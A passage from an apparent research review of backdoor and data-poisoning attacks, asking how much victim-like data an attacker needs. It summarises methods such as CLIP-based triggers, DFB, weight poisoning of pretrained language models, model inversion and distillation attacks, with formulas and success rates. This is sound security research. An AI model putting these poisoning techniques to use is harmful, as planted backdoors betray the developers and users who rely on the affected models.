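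| Close in feature space? | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The car example comes from Li and colleagues, who count the two collections as different "domains" because their images of the same class follow different distributions. The X-rays are a harder case. Suppose one of the two scanners produces higher contrast and prints a marker in the corner of each image. A radiologist would disregard both, but a network might respond to them more strongly than to the disease. An attacker with images from one scanner could then prepare a trigger that does little against a model trained on images from the other. If the network had learned to ignore contrast and markers, the same images would serve almost as well as the victim's own. Nobody could tell which of these holds just by knowing that both sets show, say, lungs.

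### Three ways to restrict the attacker

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic test of these differences in a 2023 study. In their scenario, the victim has a small private dataset and adds data from several outside sources, one of them malicious. The attacker knows the class names but cannot see the private data or the victim's model. They restricted the malicious source in three ways and attacked models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes.

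| Constraint | What the attacker has | Poisoned images, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A limited number of images from the victim's distribution, in all classes | 500 | 750 |
| Class | Images from one class only | 1,000 | 500 |
| Domain | Images from ImageNet instead | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The poisoning rates are between 1% and 2%. Most of the attacks are dirty-label, except for a version of the class constraint in which the attacker's only class is the target class.

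In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10, the team tested three triggers: a 2×2-pixel BadNets patch, a Blend overlay, and a trigger optimised on a model trained on the whole training set. An attacker under these constraints would not have such a model, but the team included the third trigger to show that even a well-prepared trigger becomes less effective. The attack success rate fell when the attacker had fewer images to poison, fewer classes to draw them from, or a smaller share of images from the right collection. It fell most for the Blend overlay. The trends were the same on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed under any constraint.

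Only some of these drops reflect similarity. A patch needs no preparation, so its success rate drops under the number constraint because the attacker inserted fewer samples, which is a limit on write access. The class and domain constraints change what the attacker's images look like, so they are more directly relevant to the first premise.

Even the domain constraint was not always tested as defined. The definition concerns images of the same class from another collection, as with the cars. In the main experiments, however, the out-of-domain images came from ImageNet classes outside a 50-class subset. A third series of tests used that subset as the victim's dataset, so the out-of-domain images in that series came from the same collection as the victim's data, but from different classes.

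### Feature entanglement

Li and colleagues argue that the choice of images to carry the trigger matters because the network uses every feature that lowers the training error, not just the trigger. The natural content of the poisoned images therefore becomes part of what activates the backdoor. They call this entanglement between benign and poisoning features.

Suppose every poisoned image shows a car with a patch and carries the label "plane". The network can fit these images by learning that a patch together with wheels and windows means "plane". When the attacker puts the patch on a ship at test time, the wheels and windows are missing, and the patch alone may not outweigh the ship's own features. If the poisoned images had shown all ten classes, the patch would have been the only thing they shared.

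The team offers three observations in support. First, the patch and the overlay perform about equally when the attacker has unrestricted data, but the patch does clearly better when the data is constrained. The overlay is an ordinary photograph blended in at 15% strength, so its features are easier to confuse with those of the images beneath it. Second, with 1,000 poisoned images in each case, the attack works best with images from all classes, less well with falsely labelled images from one class, and worst with correctly labelled images from the target class. Entanglement predicts this order, because the natural features at training time match those at test time only when the attacker draws on all classes. When the labels are true, these features also compete with the trigger. Third, heat maps of the image regions that influence a backdoored network differ considerably between images with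 the same trigger, so the network is not reacting to the trigger alone.

The explanation is plausible, and the order of the attacks is the best evidence for it, but none of the observations isolates the effect of entanglement. A patch may also survive better than an overlay because it is a sharp, fixed shape that convolutional networks detect easily. Heat maps show where a network is sensitive, but not what it would do if the natural features changed. A direct test would hold the trigger and the number of classes fixed and vary only how far the carriers' features lie from those of the test images.

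### Varied images from the wrong collection

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that attacks using 1,000 poisoned ImageNet images had consistently higher success rates than attacks using 1,000 poisoned images from a single CIFAR-10 class other than the target. The ImageNet attacker had no data from the victim's training set, so similarity to that set does not fully explain the result. The team suggests that the variety of the poisoned samples also affects how well an attack works.

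Entanglement would explain the result, because a thousand varied images share little besides the trigger, whereas a thousand images of cars also share the features of cars.

The comparison changes both the collection and the number of classes, and the team did not test images from only one ImageNet class. But in a separate series that used the same collection throughout, success also rose as the attacker had more classes. Together, the two results make it likely that the variety of classes was responsible.

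This can make an outsider more dangerous to a hospital than a partner clinic, the reverse of the usual ranking. A clinic that treats one disease has genuine scans from the right distribution, but only of one class. An outsider with a mixed public collection may have better images for carrying the trigger, provided that the hospital accepts them and does not check their labels. If the images must have true labels, the outsider loses this advantage, because only images of the target class work.

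### The satellite-image test

Constrained attackers can also prepare better triggers. Li and colleagues do this with CLIP, a public OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption. An attacker who knows the names of the victim's classes can write a caption for each one and use CLIP as a rough classifier without any of the victim's data.

The team built three techniques on it. CLIP-UAP searches for one faint pattern that makes CLIP assign any image to the target class. CLIP-CFA searches for a pattern that makes triggered images resemble each other and differ from their clean originals, and it does not depend on the target class. Clean-feature erasing leaves the trigger alone and alters the carriers. For each image $x_i$ it looks for a small change $\delta_i$ after which CLIP finds all $C$ classes equally likely:

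$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\Big\|f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x_i+\delta_i)-\big(\tfrac{1}{C},\dots,\tfrac{1}{C}\big)\Big\|^2$$

An image that CLIP can no longer match to any particular class has fewer natural features that can become entangled with the trigger. On CIFAR-100 under the number constraint, attack success rates against a VGG-16 network were 98.4% for CLIP-UAP and 98.8% for CLIP-CFA, compared with 87.8% for the patch and 82.5% for the overlay.

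CIFAR-100 consists of everyday photographs, as does much of CLIP's training data. To test the attack when the public model fits the victim's data less well, the team used UCM, a collection of aerial photographs of the United States with 100 images in each of 21 classes, such as harbours, runways and tennis courts. They trained VGG-16 on 1,050 of the 2,100 images, with a poisoning rate of 5% and "agricultural" as the target class. They compared general CLIP with a version that other developers had tuned on satellite images, and also tried general CLIP with the noise limit doubled from 8 to 16 steps on the scale of 255. The success rates below are for the class constraint, with one source class and false labels.

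| Attack | General CLIP | General CLIP, double noise | Satellite CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| BadNets patch with erasing | 66.1% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Blend overlay | 32.9% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Blend overlay with erasing | 33.8% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| CLIP-UAP | 72.2% | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| CLIP-UAP with erasing | 71.9% | 82.4% | 86.5% |
| CLIP-CFA | 58.5% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
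| CLIP-CFA with erasing | 71.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

The plain patch and overlay do not use CLIP, so their rows stay constant. They also show how much the class constraint lowers the success rate. When the attacker had images from every class, the patch succeeded 91.6% of the time and the overlay 79.8%.

Closeness in feature space clearly helped. Replacing general CLIP with the satellite version raised CLIP-UAP's success rate from 72.2% to 82.3%, with the same attacker images, classes and task. With general CLIP, preparation sometimes weakened the attack. CLIP-CFA fell more than ten points short of a simple patch, and erasing lowered the patch's success rate from 69.2% to 66.1%. A badly matched model may remove features that the victim's network does not rely on and leave the ones it uses.

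An attacker could make up much of the difference by using more visible noise. With double the noise, general CLIP brought CLIP-UAP to 78.3%, which achieved well over half of the gain from the satellite version. In this test, poor similarity made the attack more visible or less reliable but did not prevent it.

The choice of model mattered less with images from all classes. CLIP-UAP with erasing reached 96.2% using general CLIP and 99.0% using the satellite version.

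One small dataset cannot support a much stronger conclusion. The test half of UCM contains roughly 1,000 images from outside the target class, so the drop from 69.2% to 66.1% is about 31 images. The published figures are averages of five runs with no measure of spread, so it is unclear whether such a small drop would recur. The ten-point gain for CLIP-UAP is more convincing, particularly because every method that used CLIP improved with the satellite version.

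The attack also poisoned a large share of its target class. Five per cent of 1,050 is about 52 images, roughly the number of genuine training images in a class. About half of the images labelled "agricultural" were therefore poisoned, and anyone looking through the class would have seen runways or harbours. Li and colleagues also do not report whether the developers of the satellite version had tuned it on any UCM images. UCM is a common benchmark, so an overlap is possible, and it would make the satellite version look better than a model not tuned on UCM would.

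Aerial photographs differ only mildly from the images CLIP was trained on, because they are colour photographs of things with everyday names. Li and colleagues list medical images among the cases where general CLIP may not be enough. They suggest replacing it with a medical version, but they did not test one.

### DFB and the same class from another source

All the UCM attacks in the table used false labels, but similar data should matter most in clean-label attacks. Li and colleagues concede that their own techniques, like the older ones, had poor success rates when the attacker held only target-class images and kept the true labels. Doubling the permitted noise raised those rates more than sixfold in some cases, but again made the changes more visible.

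Narcissus does much better in this setting, but its attacker has samples of the victim's target class. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove that requirement in *DFB*. Their attacker knows the name of one class in the victim's task, such as "frog", and collects both frog and non-frog pictures from other sources.

The attacker first relabels this collection as "frog" and "not frog" and trains a classifier to separate the two. A second network then learns to produce a faint pattern that makes the classifier stop recognising frogs. The attacker adds this pattern to correctly labelled frog pictures. As in Label-Consistent, the attacker aims to weaken the natural features so that the victim's model relies on the trigger, but here the attacker learns what to weaken from another collection.

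The name stands for "data-free", which is misleading. The method needs no access to the victim's dataset, but it does need a surrogate dataset that includes the target class. Ma and colleagues write that the surrogate and victim datasets had no classes in common, yet their objective uses target-class images from the surrogate dataset, and their target classes are frogs, tree frogs and a speed-limit sign. In one of the two variants, the network computes a separate pattern for each image it poisons, and the published procedure takes the victim's training images as input. A real attacker would have to supply their own frog pictures to carry the patterns.

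| Victim's data | Surrogate data | Poisoned images | DFB, fixed trigger | BadNets with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 77.8% | 1.4% |
| TSRD (traffic signs) | GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 20 | 73.4% | 41.3% |

The traffic signs come closest to a specialised domain. The two traffic-sign collections share a task, a type of input and at least the target sign, and 20 images were enough for a success rate of 73.4%. When the team put a trigger made from Tiny-ImageNet into the traffic-sign data, it had no significant effect. Tiny-ImageNet and the traffic-sign data both consist of small colour images, so sharing a type of input was not enough for this method. There is no particular reason to expect a pattern that hides the features of a frog to hide those of a speed-limit sign.

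DFB therefore supports a narrower claim than its name implies, which is that an attacker doesn't need the victim's images of a class if other people's images of the same class are available. Such images are easy to find for frogs and road signs. For a rare disease or a defect in one factory's product, few images may exist outside the victim's archive, even if the name of the class is public.

### Proxy data for text models

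Research on text models allows a comparison of several proxy datasets for the same task. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied an attacker who publishes a language model with a backdoor in its weights. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data. This attacker fully controls the model's starting weights but does not alter the victim's training set, so the results apply only indirectly to attackers who can only poison data.

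The victim's model classified sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative. The attacker wanted it to classify every sentence containing a trigger, a rare string of letters, as positive. Simply training the model on poisoned examples had a success rate of 100% when the attacker used the victim's own dataset, and also when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews as a proxy. With IMDb film reviews as the proxy, the success rate was 14.5%.

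Judging by subject, IMDb should have worked better than Yelp and Amazon, because it covers the same subject as the victim's data, while they mostly cover businesses and products. This single odd result may come from unstable training, but it shows that sharing a task, classes and topic with the victim's data does not guarantee success.

Kurita and colleagues got round the problem with a better objective. Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor when its updates pull the weights in the opposite direction to the poisoning. Their method adds a penalty whenever the two directions conflict:

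$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla \hat{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_P$ is the loss on the poisoned examples, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\hat{L}_{FT}$ is the attacker's estimate of the victim's fine-tuning loss, calculated on the proxy data. This penalty raised the success rate with IMDb to 99.8%. Even a crude approximation was enough, because the proxy only has to indicate roughly which way the victim's training will move the weights.

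But the result depended on how the victim trained the model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack with a learning rate five times as high, which makes fine-tuning change the weights more. They also tried their own method, which plants the backdoor in the early layers, where fine-tuning changes the weights less.

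| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Method with the penalty | Early-layer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.5% | 15.0% |

A model without a backdoor scored just under 9% on the same measure. The older method now did badly even with the victim's own data, so the proxy did not cause its poor results. With the early-layer method, IMDb reviews worked almost as well as the real data for attacking a model trained on SST-2, but SST-2 sentences were close to useless for attacking a model trained on IMDb.

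SST-2 and IMDb both contain film reviews with the same two labels, so they match in class, task and type of input. One would not have predicted from these similarities that surrogate data works better in one direction than in the other. One possible reason for the difference is length. SST-2 consists of single sentences averaging about eleven words, while IMDb has whole reviews, and a backdoor prepared on short sentences may get too little weight when one trigger appears in a long text.

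### Knowledge levels in *The Eminence in Shadow*

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim that attackers who only poison data hardly need data similar to the victim's. They compare three levels of knowledge. The white-box attacker has data from the victim's distribution and a surrogate model of the same design as the victim's. The grey-box attacker has such data, but the surrogate's design is different. The black-box attacker has neither the data nor a model of the same design, and relies on public or synthetic data and a public model.

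The trigger is a pattern $\varphi$ blended into every image, $t(x;\varphi)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\varphi$, where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The attacker optimises the pattern so that any two images look alike to the surrogate feature extractor $F$ once they carry it:

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_i\neq x_j}\big\|F(t(x_i;\varphi))-F(t(x_j;\varphi))\big\|_2$$

This formula does not refer to any class. Feng and colleagues argue that if images of every class end up at the same point in feature space, that point must lie in the region between the classes. Few clean samples there constrain the decision boundary, so a few poisoned samples can make the model assign the region to the target class. If that is right, the attacker's data has to be varied but need not contain the target class.

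At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or five images on CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack on a ResNet-18 reached 99.8% with white-box knowledge, 96.2% with grey-box knowledge and 99.0% with black-box knowledge. The attacker's knowledge mattered more against transformers, a newer family of network designs. On CIFAR-100, the clean-label attack on ViT fell from 99.9% with white-box knowledge to 90.3% with grey-box and 87.4% with black-box. Most of that loss came from the first step, the change of design. Across all the transformer tests, moving from grey-box to black-box knowledge, where the attacker also lacks similar data, lowered the result by at most five percentage points.

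The small difference between grey-box and black-box results would nearly refute the first premise if the black-box attacker had used dissimilar data. But Feng and colleagues never name that attacker's surrogate data, and their description of the experiments defines the black-box case only by a mismatch between the designs of the two models. If the attacker's images still came from CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet, the results are not evidence about dissimilar data.

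The paper's accuracy figures are another reason for caution. Its introduction puts the loss of clean accuracy below 0.5%, but its Tiny-ImageNet results show losses of 2.2 to 7.6 points on the older network designs. Ten poisoned images among 100,000 could hardly cause losses that large, so the clean and backdoored models probably differed in some other way too.

The study gives better evidence on how much surrogate data an attacker needs than on how similar it must be. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with a surrogate dataset 5% the size of the victim's, and at least 99.5% of the time with one 15% to 20% the size. A small sample of suitable data may therefore be nearly as useful to an attacker as a large one, so even a partial leak of an archive could be serious.

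### The first premise for attackers who only poison data

A poisoner who can attach false labels usually doesn't need data similar to the victim's. BadNets showed that the trigger can be arbitrary, and the samples that carry it can come from another collection as long as they are varied. Related data still lets such an attacker use fewer or less conspicuous samples, but the attack is limited mainly by how many samples the victim accepts and whether anyone checks their labels.

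The premise is stronger for a clean-label poisoner, partly by definition. A poisoned sample's label is believable only if the sample looks like a member of the target class, so the attacker needs at least some convincing examples of that class. The experiments suggest that dozens can be enough and that they need not come from the victim. The attacker also needs a surrogate model whose features overlap with those of the victim's model. General photographs and public models met this need when the victim's data was also photographs, but less well when it was aerial images.

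A clean-label attacker therefore needs a modest number of plausible target-class samples and a model that responds to roughly the right features. Requiring "data like the victim's" is too strong if it means the victim's own records or a sample from the same distribution. Keeping an archive closed makes the samples and the model harder to get only if nobody else has similar records. That is most likely to be true of medical and industrial data, which none of these experiments used.

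## Where similar data comes from

In published threat models, the attacker gets similar data in six main ways. Sources open to anyone are mostly useful for everyday photographs. To get data that closely resembles a specialised dataset, the attacker usually has to be one of the victim's contributors or use something the victim has released.

| Source | What the attacker needs | How close it comes to the victim's data |
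|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and web collections | Internet access | Anything from the victim's own training data to a different subject |
| The attacker's own records | A place among the victim's contributors | Part of the real distribution, often a lopsided part |
| General pretrained models | A public model, usually with some labelled examples | Depends on whether both models use the same features |
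| Generated samples | A generator, often with real samples to guide it | Can look convincing, but may lack the features that matter |
| Reconstructions from a model | The victim's model weights | Close in the model's feature space, rarely in appearance |
| Condensed datasets | A small synthetic dataset that the victim has released | Same classes, with features that suit some networks better than others |

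### Public datasets and web collections

If the victim trains on public data, an attacker can download the same data. In *CBV* (2026), the attacker supplies the data instead. The target is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. The attacker posts a poisoned dataset on a public repository, and developers who download it and train on it plant the backdoor in their own models. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's network or training procedure, but doesn't need to find similar data because the poisoned dataset becomes part of the victim's training data.

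When a hospital trains on its own closed archive, an attacker has to find substitute data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes VLOOD, an attack that does this. The attacker cannot see the data for the victim's task, so they take 3,000 random image-text pairs from another dataset. They make poisoned copies by adding a 20×20-pixel patch of noise at a random position in each image. The experiments train the backdoored model on one dataset and evaluate it on another. Because the attacker trains the model, the threat comes from someone who publishes models rather than someone who slips samples into a training set.

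Many professional fields have public collections with the required three thousand pairs, but data on the right subject is harder to find. A public collection may hold only a few cases of a rare condition, and none from a sensor that one manufacturer uses. The labels may also be private. If a factory sorts faults by its own internal codes, an outsider might find pictures of similar parts but would not know which ones the factory would group together.

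### The attacker's own records

A contributor already has the part of the victim's data that they supply. In many threat models, this attacker takes part in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them.

*BadFU* (2025) considers federations with few participants, such as a group of hospitals. Because the participants are few and their data differs a great deal, one malicious participant may hold most of the data for a particular class, which would let it dominate what the shared model learns about that class. The attacker in this study adds backdoor samples to its own records before training on them.

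Rare data is harder for an attacker to find in public collections, but rarity helps an attacker who works where the data is held. Suppose five hospitals train a shared model, and one of them, the national centre for an uncommon disease, holds perhaps 80 of the federation's 100 cases. A dishonest employee there would have the right scans, taken on the right equipment and labelled as all five hospitals had agreed. The Narcissus experiments showed that target-class samples like these are the hardest part of the preparation to replace with other data.

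A contributor doesn't have the other participants' data. Because participants' records differ, their training changes the shared model in different ways, and a backdoor that works on one participant's copy can fade when the server combines the copies. *DOPA* (2025) addresses this with an attacker who controls a single participant and takes part only occasionally. Without any real data from the other participants, the attacker simulates a range of paths their training might take, then looks for a trigger that works along all of them.

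In *PCDM* (2026), a malicious participant trains a generator on its own dataset and uses it to produce poisoned records, copying the labels from the original records. The generator gives the participant more samples, but no information about conditions it has never recorded.

### General pretrained models

An attacker who borrows a public model does not have to train a surrogate. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes an attack with an unusually broad aim, a single backdoor that can make the model assign any image to any class the attacker chooses at test time. The attacker can read the labelled training set and change both images and labels, so this is a dirty-label attack.

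With a thousand classes, poisoning hundreds of images for each would mean altering a large part of the dataset. Schneider and colleagues get by with two images per class by giving similar classes similar triggers. They pass 25 images of each class through the public model and compress the resulting features to 30 numbers per image. They then compare each class's average $M_y$ with the average $c$ of all the classes, one number at a time:

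$$b_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_{y,i} > c_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This gives every class a code of 30 ones and zeros, which the attacker draws on the image as a grid of black and white squares. If two dog breeds have similar features, their grids share most squares, so a poisoned image of one breed helps the victim's network learn the trigger for the other.

The comparison below uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The baseline gives each class a random pattern of coloured squares. The attack success rate is an average over all target classes.

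| Poisoned images | Codes from the public model | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 95.7% | 100% |

The public model helps most when the attacker can poison few images. With 8,000 poisoned images, random patterns do slightly better, because 30 squares are too few to tell all the classes apart. The type of trigger also matters, since 2,000 poisoned images achieved only 0.4% when the team blended the code faintly over the whole image.

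In another experiment, the team poisoned one image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount grew, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%. Guarding only the sensitive classes would therefore not have protected them.

These results somewhat overstate how well the public model works. For ImageNet-1K, the team used a ResNet-18 that other developers had already trained on the same 1,000 classes. No such model existed for the larger collections, so the team used CLIP, the general image-and-caption model from the satellite test. With 12,000 poisoned images, the attack reached 99.73% on 2,000 classes, 91.75% on 4,000 and 47.31% on 6,000.

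The largest of these tests and the ImageNet-1K test that reached 80.1% both used two poisoned images per class, at nearly the same poisoning rate. Some of the drop to 47.31% may come from using a less suitable public model, but the number of classes and the victim's network also changed, so the experiments cannot show how much. Schneider and colleagues explicitly assume access to a similarly accurate surrogate.

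A specialised field may not meet that assumption. A public model from the right field can help, as the satellite-tuned CLIP did, but only if someone has built and released one. A model for photographs is little use for a sensor whose output is not an image. Private labels matter less here, since the attacker needs examples sorted by class but not the names of the classes. A public model saves the attacker from training a surrogate, but the attacker still needs the labelled examples, and 25 images of every class would be hard to collect for a rare disease.

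### Generated samples

An attacker who is short of data might make some with an image generator. The generated images can serve as carriers, which mainly have to look plausible, or as training data for a surrogate model. Images used for training must contain the features that the victim's model relies on.

*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) is an earlier example of generated carriers. Attackers usually alter clean images from a limited dataset. In this study, a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step) creates the starting images, guided somewhat towards images that make effective poison. An existing attack then alters them, and the attacker keeps the best. The study reports far higher success rates than earlier attacks, including when the attacker can poison only a very small share of the training set.

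More recent studies also use generators to build large parts of the attacker's dataset. *Parasite* (2025) used Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to make 20,000 clean images from captions in a standard collection of everyday scenes. It then hid target images in copies of these pictures to make the poisoned set. The models attacked in this study are also image generators.

*ME* (2025) gives success rates for generated poison, again with an image generator as the victim. The attack, SBD, is designed to make the victim reproduce a copyrighted picture when the attacker supplies the trigger. The experimenters generated 118 poisoning images for each target picture. The table shows how often the attack led to an infringing copy at three poisoning rates, averaged over ten attacks.

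| Image collection | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokemon | 6.60% | 14.55% | 16.15% |
| Style | 11.57% | 16.66% | 16.78% |
| Midjourney | 20.75% | 29.83% | 36.48% |
| DiffusionDB | 23.78% | 34.20% | 51.20% |

These rates are low next to those for classifiers, although copying a particular picture is harder than changing a label. The differences between collections are more informative. The attack worked best on Midjourney and DiffusionDB, which both consist of AI-generated pictures. Generated poison may blend in better with generated data, but the collections also differ in subject and style, so this explanation is tentative.

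Text attackers often start from real examples. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a language model rewrites clean texts from the training data so that their style acts as the trigger while their content still matches their labels. The rewriting makes the poison harder to notice, but the attacker still needs the clean texts.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a threat that is easy to confuse with these. The attacker tampers with a diffusion model so that its output contains hidden triggers, and the victim uses that model to produce extra training images. These images carry the backdoor into the victim's model, but the attacker does not use them as surrogate data.

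### Why a general generator may miss what matters

A generator can produce a convincing scan that lacks the signs of the disease. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from training images, and the usual training loss is an average over the whole image. A 10×10-pixel lesion covers about 0.04% of a 512×512-pixel scan, so leaving it out or putting it somewhere anatomically impossible barely increases the loss, even though a diagnostic classifier might depend entirely on that lesion.

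Captions add to the problem because generators learn from them which words go with which images, and a web caption may say "chest X-ray" without mentioning what the radiologist found. If a generator has seen few examples labelled with the name of a finding, asking for that finding may produce a typical chest X-ray with some vaguely abnormal marks. For a private defect code, it has no labelled examples at all. General generators also produce ordinary colour pictures, whereas specialised equipment may record depth, vibration or finer differences in brightness than a colour photograph can hold.

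These are reasons to expect a gap, but the backdoor literature seems to lack a direct test for one. Such a test would involve training one surrogate model on real specialised records and another on generated ones, then comparing how well triggers prepared on each worked against the same victim model.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies a victim who enlarges a training set with images generated from the originals, and an attacker who poisons some of the generated images of the target class. It compares its own method for generated images with existing attacks applied to both natural and generated images. This comparison tests generated images as carriers for the trigger, but not as training data for a surrogate model.

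Specialised generators could supply the missing data, but they need specialised data themselves. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) concerns models that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors. When only a few samples of an activity exist, a diffusion model generates more sensor data to train on. The paper assumes that the attacker holds part of the diffusion model's training data or has some control over it, so the attacker still needs real sensor records.

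### Reconstructions from a model

In model inversion, an attacker who has a trained model builds a replacement dataset from some of the information the model retains about its training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, used this method against models that had been published without their training data. In their scenario, the attacker can inspect and change every weight, and wants to republish the model with a backdoor.

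Retraining a model on triggered inputs alone could damage its ordinary behaviour, so the attacker also needs normal-looking inputs for every class. Liu and colleagues reconstructed them by searching for an input $x$ that makes the model confident in class $k$:

$$x_k^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\,\big(1-f_k(x)\big)^2$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the model's confidence in that class. For face recognition, the search started from an average of faces in an unrelated public dataset, and a smoothing step removed specks that the retrained model might otherwise have learned. The team also designed the trigger from the model, choosing a pattern that strongly activated particular neurons inside it.

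Most of the reconstructed faces looked nothing like the people they represented, but they still worked as training data. The table shows results for four of the five models the team attacked. The "outside" data came from similar collections that the models' developers had not used.

| Model | ASR on original data | ASR on outside data | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 95.5% | 100% | 2.6 points |
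| Speech recognition | 100% | 100% | 3.0 points |
| Age recognition | 100% | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Sentence attitude | 90.8% | 88.6% | 3.5 points |

The fifth model steered a simulated car. Its steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 when a roadside billboard showed the trigger, and the car left the track.

Liu and colleagues also tried public data in place of reconstructions, retraining the face model on triggered photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which shares no people with the original training set. The backdoor worked on 99% of triggered faces from the public collection but only 36% of triggered faces from the original one. The public photographs were therefore a poor substitute for the victim's data, although the retraining method also differed. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to that method, which changes the weights only slightly and so largely preserves what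 the model had learned about the original people.

Even with reconstructed data, the backdoor sometimes worked less well on the original faces than on outside ones. With the most transparent trigger tested, it succeeded 36.2% of the time on the original faces and 91.0% of the time on outside ones. An attacker who tested the backdoor only on public photographs would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the original faces.

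Model inversion works better than most other sources when labels are private or inputs are unusual. The attacker can reconstruct an input for each of the model's outputs, even if an outsider would not understand the output's name, and the experiments covered sound and text as well as images. The attacker should also be able to reconstruct inputs for rare classes if the model has learned those classes well.

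Reconstructing training data this way requires the model's weights, so an attacker who can only send inputs to an online service cannot do it. It also cannot help someone poison the first version of a model, because that model does not exist yet. Reconstructions that look nothing like real faces would make poor carriers for a backdoor, because a person checking the training data would notice them. The main danger is to owners who publish a model and assume that withholding the training data protects it.

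### Condensed datasets

Some owners may prefer to release a condensed version of their data. Dataset distillation turns a large training set into a few synthetic images that teach a model much of what the full set would. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which 100 synthetic images replaced the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A model trained on the 100 images was 64.6% accurate, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the full set.

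A condensed set is hard to poison directly. When the same team added a trigger to one of the 100 images, the attack success rate was only 15.2%, and anyone can check 100 images by hand. The team's own two attacks take place during condensation instead, with the attacker running the distillation service and handling the original data. The more advanced attack had success rates close to 100%.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Distillation*, removed the need for the original data. Their attacker intercepts a clean condensed set on its way to users, alters it and passes it on. First the attacker trains a model on the condensed set. From that model they reconstruct five images per class, much as in model inversion, and add a trigger to them. Finally they adjust the condensed images to balance two aims:

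$$L=\alpha L_{\mathrm{BA}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{BA}}$ measures how poorly the backdoor works on the reconstructed images, and $L_{\mathrm{tr}}$ measures how much training on the altered set differs from training on the clean one. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two.

The results below are for ConvNet, a small network that both the attacker and the victim used. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The CIFAR-100 rows use two distillation methods.

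| Original data | Condensed images per class | ASR | Accuracy, clean set | Accuracy, altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 27.8% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 42.6% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 99.8% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 41.9% | 23.3% | 8.4% |

In the first four rows, the backdoor worked reliably, but few people would deploy any of those models except the one for digits. In the last row, the attack usually failed and also reduced the model's accuracy by almost two thirds, a drop that a victim with a few test images would notice.

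Yang, Yan and colleagues describe the attack as highly effective across network designs, but their results only partly support this. When the attacker used ConvNet, many victims with other networks were still vulnerable. When the attacker used a different network, average success rates on CIFAR-10 were between 18% and 77%, and repeated runs varied widely. Some results near zero are weak evidence for or against the claim. On CIFAR-100 with one image per class, two of the victim's networks had success rates of 0.00% and 0.03%, but their accuracy with the clean set was under 2%, barely better than guessing among 100 classes.

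In principle, condensed data suits an attack on a model in a specialised field, because it includes every class that the owner chose to release, under the owner's own labels. In the experiments by Yang, Yan and colleagues, each class had the same number of condensed images, so a rare condition would be as well represented as a common one. It is uncertain whether those images would preserve a faint sign of disease. All five collections tested consist of small pictures of digits, clothing or everyday objects, and the attack performed poorly on the more detailed of the two CIFAR-100 sets.

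## Attacks that use unrelated data or none

Restricted access to records is a much smaller obstacle to an attacker who can change the victim's model. Since 2021, researchers have planted backdoors in trained models using celebrity portraits, forest records and random noise, all unrelated to the models' tasks.

An attacker who can modify a trained model but cannot read the victim's records can often use the model where a poisoner would need data. The model already encodes much of the useful information in those records, and it will classify any input the attacker gives it. The attacker can also keep adjusting the model until the backdoor works, whereas a poisoner must prepare samples before the model exists and has no control over how the victim trains it.

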